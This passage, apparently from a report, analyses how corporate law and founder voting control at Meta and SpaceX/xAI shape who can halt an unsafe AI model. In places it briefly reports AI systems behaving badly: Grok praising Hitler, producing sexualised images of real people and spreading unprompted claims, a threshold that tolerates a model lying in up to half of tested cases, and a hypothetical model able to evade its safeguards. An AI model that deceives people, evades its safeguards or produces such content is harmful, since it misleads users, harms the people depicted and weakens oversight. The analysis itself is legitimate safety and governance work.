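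Without such a statute, directors still have a choice. Laster rejected the idea that they must ignore wider harm, because a company that becomes "a pariah" will struggle to create lasting value for its own shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that boards have no duty to serve diversified investors in this way, but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on their freedom to do so. That doubt would matter most for a halt that protected the public without benefiting the company.

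### What changes for a public benefit corporation

Directors of a public benefit corporation can justify that kind of halt more easily. They have to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people affected and the stated public benefit, so they can count safety as a reason in itself without showing that it will eventually make money.

The first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors came in July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created this type of company. MPower, a public benefit corporation that finances international students, needed $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to meet the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders, which already owned 25.5% of the stock, offered $20 million on condition that they could convert about $109 million of existing debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last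 funding round in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake to nearly 85%. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and some of the shareholders sued.

Under the *Revlon* doctrine, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that directors of public benefit corporations have no such duty, because they cannot put price above everything else and also balance three interests. He left open whether a court might still ask if they had balanced those interests reasonably, because the statute's safe harbour made it unnecessary to decide. The safe harbour treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".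 Cook read the last condition as a ban on waste, which Delaware courts find only when a company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up.

The MPower shareholders conceded that the committee was independent and complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook ruled that they had to allege failures concerning all three interests to show that the directors were uninformed, and he dismissed the case because they had addressed only money. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) points out that the directors won because the shareholders never properly alleged a failure to balance. The directors did not have to show that they had balanced the interests.

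The six-month halt is easier to defend under these rules. The directors could record in their minutes that it will cost shareholders $1.2 billion, that they expect no financial return and that they consider the public's safety worth the price. That record would help the directors by showing that they considered both the shareholders and the public, whereas in an ordinary company it would be the shareholder's best evidence against them.

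Directors would take a bigger risk by refusing to consider the cost at all, since shareholders' interests are part of what they must balance. Even then, damages would be unlikely. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when applying a charter provision that protects directors from damages, unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

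The shareholder would also need a large enough stake to sue over the balance. At a listed company worth $500 billion, $2 million in shares, or 0.0004% of the company, is enough. At a private company of the same value, the plaintiffs would need 2%, or $10 billion in shares. A public benefit corporation therefore becomes much more exposed to lawsuits over the balance once it lists, whether the shareholders want more caution or less.

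The law would be less helpful to a shareholder who wanted the company to stop selling. The statute does not set the relative weights of the three interests, so directors who considered the danger and kept selling could use the same safe harbour. Nobody could plausibly call it waste to sell a model that earns $200 million a month. The people at risk could not sue, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it must publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it. In MPower's case, the public benefit form protected a deal that handed control to two lenders, and Cook did not need to consider whether students were better off.

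A company can also give up the status. Cooley explains that until 2020 this took a supermajority vote, and dissenting shareholders in Delaware had appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair price for their shares. Delaware removed both rules that year. Now the board ordinarily has to propose a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the votes have to approve it, unless the charter requires more. A founder with 55% of the votes and a cooperative board could therefore drop the status even if every other shareholder objected.

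### Whether a board can bind the next one

A board's resolution to halt sales of a model for six months lasts only as long as the directors in office want it to. If shareholders replace the board in the third month, the new directors can put the model back on sale the same day. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), a takeover-defence case which Laster quotes, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the law gives any newly elected board "full power to manage and direct" the company.

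Newmark and Buckmaster had tried to solve a version of this problem at craigslist. They already controlled the company and wanted its culture to survive them. Chandler thought their rights plan would not have achieved this even if the aim had been legitimate. The plan restricted how eBay could sell its shares but did not stop later directors from changing the culture.

A charter provision can bind later boards. Laster described three kinds that would have given McRitchie what he wanted: a narrow statement of the company's purpose, a limit on the directors' powers and a clause redirecting their duties. A court can declare acts outside a narrow purpose void. By the same reasoning, a charter could bar the company from selling any model that has failed a specified safety test. Later directors could not drop the rule on their own, because changing the charter also requires a shareholder vote.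 But if one founder holds a majority of the votes, the founder and the board can remove the rule together.

Directors can also bind the company by contract, but the law on contracts with its own shareholders changed after a dispute at Moelis & Company, an investment bank. Ken Moelis took the bank public in 2014. According to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), he kept 96.8% of the votes and signed an agreement that required the board to get his approval for major decisions. His votes already let him replace the directors, and the agreement also let him veto their decisions. A pension fund sued in March 2023, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that the vetoes were unenforceable because they took away a significant part of the board's authority and were not in the charter.

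Delaware's legislature responded by adding section 122(18) to its corporation law. The section took effect on 1 August 2024, less than six months after the ruling, as Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* recounts. The current Delaware Code lets a company promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of specified people or bodies. The Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB313* requires the other party to be a current or prospective shareholder, or someone who benefits from owning the stock. The company must receive something in return, but the board sets the minimum and may accept the shareholder's promise to do, or not do, something. A court will not enforce a term against the company if it contradicts the charter or would be unlawful in the charter.

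The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on 20 January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on whether the challenged provisions were void or voidable. A provision is void if the company could never lawfully adopt it, and a shareholder can challenge it at any time. If the company could have adopted it lawfully but used the wrong method, the provision is only voidable, and a challenge can come too late. Moelis's company could have put his vetoes in its charter, so they were at most voidable. The fund sued almost nine years after the agreement took effect, well past the usual three-year limit.

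The court did not decide whether the vetoes had been valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court avoided the substance of section 122(18). New agreements of this kind therefore depend on the statute for their validity. Shareholders can still object to how a company uses such an agreement. Jenner & Block warn that a court may find that directors breached their duties even when the contract permits what they did.

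The directors in the example could have used such a contract to give an independent shareholder a veto over restarting the model for six months. The contract would have bound the new board, but the shareholder could waive the veto or agree to end the contract, and members of the public would normally have no right to enforce it. A founder could use the same kind of contract to stop a worried board from ordering a halt. Moelis's agreement gave the founder more control over the board and did not restrain the founder.

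### Limits on a controlling shareholder

A founder with most of the votes could remove the directors as soon as they ordered the halt, rather than waiting for the third month. The law limits that power only loosely. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), as Laster summarises it, the Court of Chancery ruled that controllers who use their rights as shareholders must not knowingly or through gross negligence harm the company or its other shareholders. Controllers who take over the board's work owe the same duties as directors.

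This duty does little to protect a safety halt. If the founder replaces the board and restarts the model, the company earns $200 million a month again, and the other shareholders may welcome this. The duty is a bigger problem for a founder who replaces a reluctant board to impose the halt. A shareholder could claim that the founder knowingly harmed the company, though the founder could answer that the halt served the company's long-term value.

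Delaware's March 2025 amendments, known as SB 21, gave controllers more protection from lawsuits. They bar damages against a controller for carelessness alone, which weakens the gross-negligence part of the *Sears Hometown* rule. They also created a safe harbour for deals between a company and its controller. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), a deal qualifies if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested minority shareholders approve it, though some deals need both approvals. A court cannot block a qualifying deal or award damages over it. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld these rules, including their application to earlier deals, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on 27 February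 2026.

The same law narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026). This change makes it harder to find out how a board weighed a safety risk. Cook faulted the MPower shareholders for not requesting records before they sued, but a shareholder who requests them now may receive fewer.

The safe harbour matters for the six-month halt mainly if the controller also owns a competing AI company. The halt would send customers to the competitor, and the other shareholders could argue that the controller had ordered it for that reason. The controller might then have to prove that the halt was fair to the company, and would be safer leaving the decision to directors with no interest in the competitor.

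## Meta: one founder with a majority of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded Facebook in 2004, is chairman and chief executive of its parent company, Meta Platforms. He owns about 13.4% of Meta and controls 60.6% of the votes (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). Meta's Class A shares trade on Nasdaq and carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and convert to Class A shares when sold.

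Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in late April 2026. The Class B shares, almost all of which belong to Zuckerberg, made up 13.5% of the company and carried 60.9% of the votes. For his own stake, with k = 10 and α = 0.134, the voting formula gives

v = 1.34 / (1.34 + 0.866) = 60.7%

This matches the reported figure apart from rounding. His control gap is about 47 percentage points.

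In 2013 Zuckerberg had 53.7% of the votes. His percentage has grown because Meta bought back Class A shares, which removed votes held by other people. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has bought nothing for four quarters, to keep cash for AI. Meanwhile, the Class A shares it issues to employees are diluting his voting power.

Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes lets him choose the whole board. All twelve directors stand for election every year. In May 2026, shareholders withheld 859 million votes from one of them, John Elkann, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the annual meeting. Elkann still won with 83% of the total, although 56% of the other votes went against him if every Class B share backed him.

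### Years of losses on virtual reality, then AI

Zuckerberg renamed the company Meta in 2021 to signal a bet on the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, had an operating loss of about $10 billion that year and $14 billion the next. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital held Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to cap its metaverse spending at $5 billion a year. In a widely held company, a letter like that can begin a campaign to replace the board. At Meta the losses grew to about $16 billion in 2023, $18 billion in 2024 and $19 billion in 2025. The losses over the five years total about $77 billion, and the owner of a 13.4% stake bears roughly $10 billion of that.

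Investors did have some influence. Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022, and that November the company cut 11,000 jobs. But Zuckerberg kept the project that Gerstner had wanted to shrink.

Meta has greatly increased its spending on AI. It reported capital spending of $72.2 billion for 2025 and expects $135 billion to $140 billion for 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 26%, but costs rose 68% and operating profit fell 37% (Meta, 2026). Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion. Zuckerberg said the investments "are paying off" and pointed to Muse Wonder, the company's first frontier model.

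It is too early to say whether the AI spending reflects the kind of vision that Goshen and Hamdani think founders need control to pursue, or the indulgence that Bebchuk and Kastiel fear. But the virtual-reality losses show that Zuckerberg can keep an unpopular and expensive project going for years. He could probably sustain an equally expensive safety measure for as long if he believed in it as strongly.

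### How outside shareholders voted

At the same annual meeting, shareholders voted on a proposal to give every Meta share one vote. It suggested phasing out the extra Class B votes within about seven years (NorthStar AM, *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Opposition Statement*, 2026). The table compares support for this and five other proposals, counting only votes for and against. The last column excludes the Class B votes, on the assumption that all were cast against each proposal.

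| Proposal, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Class B votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | about 85% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | about 65% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | about 33% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | about 21% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate | 6.6% | about 21% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | about 11% |

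*Meta AGM Results*, from the shareholder newsletter corpgov, also excluded Zuckerberg's shares and found 21.3% support for the chatbot proposal and 11.1% for the child-safety proposal.

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal for equal voting. The proposals on AI and safety would have failed even without his votes, because most outside shareholders also opposed them. This evidence suggests that giving those shareholders control would not have made Meta more cautious. The evidence is limited because the proposals only asked the board to act, and a shareholder who cares about children's safety may still think another report is useless. Shareholder opinion also shifts. ICCR (2026), a coalition of socially minded investors, reports that a 2025 proposal on hate won more than 46% of the independent votes by the sponsors' count.

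The sponsors of the child-safety proposal held over $800 million of Class A stock. In their case for the proposal (ICCR, 2026), they cited a New Mexico jury that had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms. Meta has since agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion over ten years to settle litigation over teenagers' mental health, according to *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* (Libbey, 2026). If Meta pays the full amount, Zuckerberg will bear about $2.5 billion of it through his 13.4% stake, and the other shareholders will bear about $16.1 billion.

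### The plan for non-voting shares

Facebook proposed non-voting Class C shares in 2016. Holders of more than 70% of the disinterested shares voted against the plan, but Zuckerberg's votes carried it. Shareholders sued, and in September 2017 the company abandoned the plan five days before trial, as Libbey recounts.

The idea came up again when Meta decided in late 2025 that it needed outside capital for AI. In May 2026 management forecast that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). Meta could raise the money by selling Class A shares, but each new share would add a vote that Zuckerberg did not control.

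His majority was not in immediate danger. If a founder holds a fraction v of T votes, the company can issue (2v − 1)T new one-vote shares before the founder's share of the votes falls to half. Meta had about 5.63 billion votes in October, so the limit was about 1.19 billion shares, or roughly $700 billion at $600 a share. Gerut reports the same sum from Meta's filing.

California's Proposition 40, a proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, threatened to shrink that margin. Selling enough shares to pay the tax could have cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes to about 53%, according to a filing described in *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026). Meta could then have raised only about $200 billion before he lost his majority.

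Under the October 2026 plan, every shareholder would receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own. The number of shares would double and each would be worth about half as much, as in a two-for-one stock split. Zuckerberg could freely sell 20% of his Class C shares, but the other 80% would be what Meta calls "stapled". According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the plan, for each stapled share he sold, he would also have to sell a voting share or convert a Class B share into a Class A share, so he would lose votes whenever he sold stapled shares.

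The restriction would lift from another 2.5% of Zuckerberg's original Class C shares for each quarter that he works full-time as an executive or executive chair. After 32 quarters, or eight years, he could sell all of them and keep all his votes. Meta would also issue another Class C dividend each time its share price doubled from $580.60, provided that returns averaged at least 10% a year. In return, Zuckerberg promised to live in California, or wherever Meta is based, for eight years while he leads the company.

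Selling non-voting shares would lower his share of Meta's losses while leaving his share of the votes unchanged. Suppose Meta has N voting shares and he owns αN of them. After the dividend there are 2N shares, and he owns αN voting shares and αN Class C shares. If he sells a fraction s of his Class C shares, his stake in the company becomes

α(2 − s) / 2

| Zuckerberg's position | Stake in the company | Share of the votes | His part of a $10 billion loss |
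|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | 13.4% | 60.6% | $1.34 billion |
| After selling 20% of his Class C shares | 12.1% | 60.6% | $1.21 billion |
| After selling all of them, eight years on | 6.7% | 60.6% | $0.67 billion |

These figures assume that Meta issues no other shares. If it sold Class C shares to the public, Zuckerberg's stake would fall further. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, he would then accept a loss to the company of $1.5 billion, up from about $750 million, in exchange for a private benefit of $100 million, whether he wanted to be cautious or reckless.

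### What the independent directors obtained

Three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu, formed a special committee to negotiate with Zuckerberg. They met 33 times over eight months. According to Meta's account, which Rijo summarises, Zuckerberg told them that he would not support a significant sale of stock that reduced his voting power. A chief executive has no automatic veto over a share sale that the board approves, but Zuckerberg has little need for one because he can replace the board.

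In August Zuckerberg asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, according to a shareholder complaint that draws on Meta's filing. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that the committee called this "excessive". At one point its members discussed resigning. On 9 September Zuckerberg told a board dinner that he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale in four days. The two sides agreed terms on 14 September.

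The committee had reduced 20 shares to one, avoided the pay package and obtained the limits on Zuckerberg's sales. It had also sought provisions that would eventually end his special voting control, but he refused.

The board approved the plan on 19 October. The next day, companies through which Zuckerberg holds shares carrying 56.1% of the votes gave written consent. Meta told investors in its *Information Statement* (2026) that the law required no other shareholder approval, and it did not hold a vote. Californians rejected the tax in November, but the agreement remained in place.

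Besides citing the founder's tax bill, the board said it wanted shares that Meta could use to raise capital, pay employees and buy companies without diluting existing shareholders' votes. It also argued that Zuckerberg's ownership made a pay package unnecessary and so saved shareholders the expense.

### The lawsuit

On 27 October two union pension and benefit funds and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and the other directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They allege that he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares and to leave California. Meta has disclosed that he opposed a large share sale that would dilute him, but the bullying claim comes from the plaintiffs. They argue that the threat to leave was empty because the tax would have applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026. They also allege that the three committee members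 were not independent. Xu had disclosed a friendship with Zuckerberg and, according to the complaint, gave at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax.

The dispute over the committee's independence could decide the case, because the safe harbour in Delaware's 2025 amendments may protect the plan if the committee was disinterested. Meta says the committee was disinterested and recommended the plan unanimously, and it has promised to "vigorously defend" the case.

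In November the court set a January hearing on whether to block the plan temporarily. It refused Meta's request for a full trial before 19 January 2027, when the plan was due to take effect (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Meta has since agreed not to issue the shares while the case proceeds. The court will try ten combined lawsuits in April 2027 (Scott 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide*). It has not yet ruled on whether the plan is fair. In a similar dispute, the same court blocked a restructuring designed to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, then let the company seek an immediate appeal (Law360, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*).

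The delay affects up to $60 billion of a $95 billion fundraising plan. Meta had not agreed terms for its Class C sales and did not expect them to begin before 2027 (EconoTimes, *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More*, 2026). It went ahead with a sale of 40 million voting Class A shares at $625 each (EconoTimes, *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share*, 2026). Once Meta issues those shares, Zuckerberg's share of the votes will fall to about 60.2%, other things equal. Raising the remaining $60 billion the same way would lower his share by less than another percentage point.

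### Who could order or enforce a safety measure

Suppose testers find that Meta's newest model can evade its safeguards, and fixing it would take three months and cost $10 billion. Zuckerberg could pause the project that day to fix it. If directors objected, he could remove them without waiting for a meeting, because he can vote by written consent, as the approval of the Class C plan showed. Company law would probably protect the decision if he gave a plausible business reason for it.

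If Mark Zuckerberg wanted to carry on, nobody inside Meta could force him to stop. Executives report to him, directors need his votes to keep their seats, and outside shareholders would lose even if they all voted against him. The special committee had some leverage over the Class C plan because independent approval offered legal protection for a deal that benefited him personally. He doesn't need that approval to release a model, so directors who wanted a halt could do little more than try to persuade him or resign.

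Directors also could not hold Zuckerberg to a halt he had already announced, unless a law or a contract with an outsider required it. The Class C agreement does penalize him for breaking a different kind of promise. If he sells stapled shares without giving up the required voting shares, and does not correct an inadvertent error in time, some of his Class B shares automatically become Class A shares. He would lose votes, so the penalty would not weaken as his financial stake shrank. A safety promise could carry a similar penalty, although Zuckerberg has already refused to let his special votes expire. The present agreement covers share sales and where he lives, and has no safety test.

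According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, Meta's management defends founder control as a way to keep a long-term focus, and says that a lead independent director and independent committees provide oversight. Zuckerberg told an audience in 2025, "I basically don't believe in delegation." The best safety argument for founder control is speed. In an emergency, one person who knows the company can act without spending days persuading a divided board. The public also knows whom to blame if he fails to act.

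The chief executive of a widely held company can also halt a product quickly, but shareholders cannot remove Zuckerberg for doing so. He has not used this protection to slow AI development, and he declined to join the 2026 pacing proposal. The complaint in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* alleged that he had rejected safety changes to Facebook because they would reduce engagement. He is accountable to the public mainly through his reputation, regulators and the courts.

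Meta's need for capital also limits Zuckerberg's freedom. Investors cannot outvote him, but they can refuse to buy Meta's shares or offer less for them. At $600 a share, Meta would have to issue 100 million shares to raise $60 billion. If a long safety halt cut the price to $450, it would have to issue about 133 million, further diluting every existing shareholder's claim on the profits, including Zuckerberg's.

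## SpaceX and xAI: a founder who cannot be removed without his consent

Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that also makes images. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. The AI business now calls itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026), though xAI is the more familiar name.

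SpaceX began trading on 12 June 2026 after selling shares at $135 each, which valued it at nearly $1.8 trillion. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus filed nine days earlier, describes how Musk controls the company.

### Musk's votes and his stake

SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. In its prospectus, SpaceX calculated that Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering. The prospectus also gives a figure of 84.4%, which includes 350 million shares that Musk has the option to buy and is based on a slightly different share count.

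Musk has 46.4% of the company if one counts about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote but has not yet earned, and 40.5% if one does not. These shares carry about a fifth of all the votes. SpaceX granted them as performance pay in two awards in early 2026. He keeps a billion of them only if SpaceX establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars, and the other 302 million only if it builds data centres beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Both awards also require the company to reach a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion.

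On either figure, Musk has more at stake than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. If a safety halt cost each company $10 billion, Musk would bear at least $4 billion of the loss at SpaceX, and Zuckerberg about $1.3 billion at Meta.

### The removal rule

SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive on their own, whereas Meta's directors could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them. Under SpaceX's charter, Musk can be removed as director, chairman or chief executive only if holders of a majority of the Class B votes agree. He owns more than 90% of the Class B shares, so Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* describes his removal as "effectively a self-vote".

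Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight named in the prospectus. Musk's majority of all the votes lets him choose the other three. Like Zuckerberg, he can remove directors by written consent.

Musk could keep these rights even after losing his majority of the total vote. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold, so the class shrinks as he sells. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so he would need only slightly more than that, or 3.6% of the company, to keep a majority of the class. If he sold everything else, he would have about 22% of all the votes but would still choose five of the eight directors and could block his own removal.

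The unearned shares outnumber everyone else's Class B shares by almost three to one, so Musk could sell every share he fully owns and still keep both powers while he remained employed. He would then have no vested shares to lose value, though the unearned ones could still make him very rich if SpaceX met its targets. There is no sign that he plans this, and *'Tap dancing through a minefield'* (Occhino, 2026) reports that he can't sell much of his stock for a year after the listing. SpaceX warned investors that he has no obligation to keep any of it after that.

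SpaceX says its takeover protections make bidders negotiate with the company, which can lead to better terms. It also argues that Musk's large holding gives him a reason to help the company succeed. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objects that the Class B shares' ten votes each and their holders' right to elect most of the board reinforce each other. That right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists, and no sunset clause ends it on a fixed date. Musk can also pass Class B shares to relatives without converting them, so his family could inherit control.

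Musk has endorsed pacing, and SpaceX's directors could not dismiss him for slowing xAI down, but they could not hold him to a slowdown either. At Meta, dismissing Zuckerberg might at least delay a dangerous launch by a day and would alert the public. SpaceX's board can't force even that delay, because it can't dismiss Musk without his consent. It could vote to stop a launch, but he could remove most of its members the same day.

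### Limits on lawsuits and proposals

SpaceX moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit (a lawsuit on the company's behalf). SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, though shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it. Apart from Musk, the only holder in the prospectus's ownership table with that much is Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director.

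Shareholders who reach the threshold must still prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Carelessness about a dangerous model, however serious, would not be enough.

The same 3% minimum applies to most shareholder proposals. The sponsors of Meta's child-safety proposal held over $800 million of stock, less than a sixtieth of what they would need at SpaceX. Sponsors must also hold their shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet this rule without asking for Musk's support.

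SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders to sue first in the Texas Business Court. A dispute goes to arbitration, where private arbitrators decide the case instead of a judge, only if another court issues a final refusal to transfer it to that court. Occhino describes SpaceX as pushing shareholders' claims into mandatory arbitration, but the bylaws make arbitration a fallback. They also rule out class actions and juries wherever the case is heard. Anyone who challenges an arbitration result in court must file the papers under seal as far as the law allows, so the public might never learn what the company knew about a safety risk.

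Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) ranks the system among the most comprehensive that a major company has adopted when going public. SpaceX acknowledges that courts may refuse to enforce parts of it, and that its attempt to bring federal securities claims into a state court is untested. Before the listing, the California pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State said that no company this large had ever listed in the United States with arrangements that, taken as a whole, favoured its managers so heavily.

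These barriers would also protect a cautious decision. To challenge a six-month halt to Grok in court, a shareholder would need allies with $53 billion of stock and evidence of something close to deliberate wrongdoing. But the bylaws bind only shareholders, so state governments, customers and employees can still sue.

### A public purpose that lasted 14 months

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing public state records, that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. xAI had not announced the change, and one of Musk's lawyers continued to describe the company as a public benefit corporation in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

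The public learned of the change about 15 months after it was approved. A shareholder vote offers little protection when the founder controls the company, and the people the purpose was meant to benefit had no chance to protest because nobody told them about the change.

Losing the status did not by itself make Grok more dangerous, since directors have wide discretion over safety with or without it. But anyone who trusted xAI because of its legal form was relying on a promise that the company could withdraw without telling them. An independent mission guardian with a veto over the change would have made withdrawing it much harder, and a duty to announce the change in advance would at least have given employees and customers time to object.

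### xAI's safety promises and Grok

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Each company was to specify in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, in time for the next summit, but the draft covered only future models that were not yet in development. The company said it would issue a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI released the new framework on 20 August, more than three months late. The delay carried no penalty, and xAI did not need anyone's permission to miss the date.

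The August framework deals mainly with people who might use Grok to make weapons or attack computer systems, and with the risk of losing control of a model. Its numerical limits include an answer rate below 5% on restricted questions about dangerous subjects and a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI deserves some credit for setting limits that outsiders can check, but the honesty limit is very loose, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass.

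xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it for this. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published the results about six weeks after the release, which was too late for outsiders to raise concerns before people began using the model.

xAI's response to failures has been mixed. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions and promised to publish those instructions, review changes to them more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. It did publish them, so anyone can check part of how Grok works. In July, however, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that faulty code,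 active for 16 hours, had led Grok to imitate extremist posts on X. It removed the code, but the safeguards it promised in May had not prevented a worse incident.

Around the start of 2026, users used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI first limited image-making on X to paying customers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that New Mexico has sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the company ignored warnings from staff.

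A former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX days before the listing, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). Kim says he complained repeatedly that the company was not making safety a priority, and worried that Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026)). The claims in both lawsuits remain unproven. If the claims about staff warnings are true, employees saw problems early but had no way to make the company act on them.

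xAI has continued to work on safety, and Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, covers changes it made in September. But its framework's limits were aimed at weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model could meet all of them and still praise Hitler or make sexual images of children.

### One decision for several businesses

Suppose testers find a serious flaw in Grok, and Musk has to decide whether to stop training its successor for three months. Zuckerberg would face a similar choice at Meta, but Musk would also have to consider how stopping would affect his other companies and the people he does business with.

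Musk runs Tesla and owns about 20% of it. Tesla sold xAI $506 million of goods and services in 2025, including large batteries, and slower growth at xAI could reduce those sales. Valor, Gracias's firm, leases computing equipment to xAI under three agreements totalling $20.2 billion. xAI paid $1.9 billion under them in the first four months of 2026 and would probably owe similar sums during a halt. Gracias also sits on the committee that reviews Musk's pay and recommends new directors. Musk has a reason to keep AI growing, because 302 million of his unearned shares depend on data centres in space and would be worth about $41 billion at the offering price.

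A company with several businesses may also survive a halt more easily. SpaceX could keep launching rockets and selling satellite internet while it fixed Grok, whereas a company that sold only AI might run out of money. This advantage is limited because SpaceX was losing money when it went public.

Musk could also move AI work out of SpaceX. The company's charter allows him to own businesses that compete with it, and Tesla is already working with SpaceX on AI projects. If a promise covered only SpaceX, he could halt work at xAI while Tesla continued similar research. SpaceX's shareholders would then bear the cost, and the public might be no safer.

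SpaceX's audit committee reviews many deals between the company and its insiders, but it has no special power over whether to train or release a model. Shareholders of Musk's companies have also struggled to influence deals between those companies. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a non-binding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI. The proposal received more votes for than against, but it failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against. Two months later, Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI anyway.

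In October 2026 Musk said that independent directors at Tesla and SpaceX were considering a merger of the two companies, which would be worth about $3.5 trillion together. He called himself a "conflicted party" and is staying out of the talks, an arrangement he described as an "odd kabuki dance" (Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*). The two committees of directors had not finished their review by the end of November (Scott (2026), in *Independent Committees Hold The Key*). Legal experts told The Business Times that objecting shareholders could do little (*Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026)). Musk still has power over the outcome, because SpaceX's charter requires Class B holders to approve certain mergers in a separate vote.

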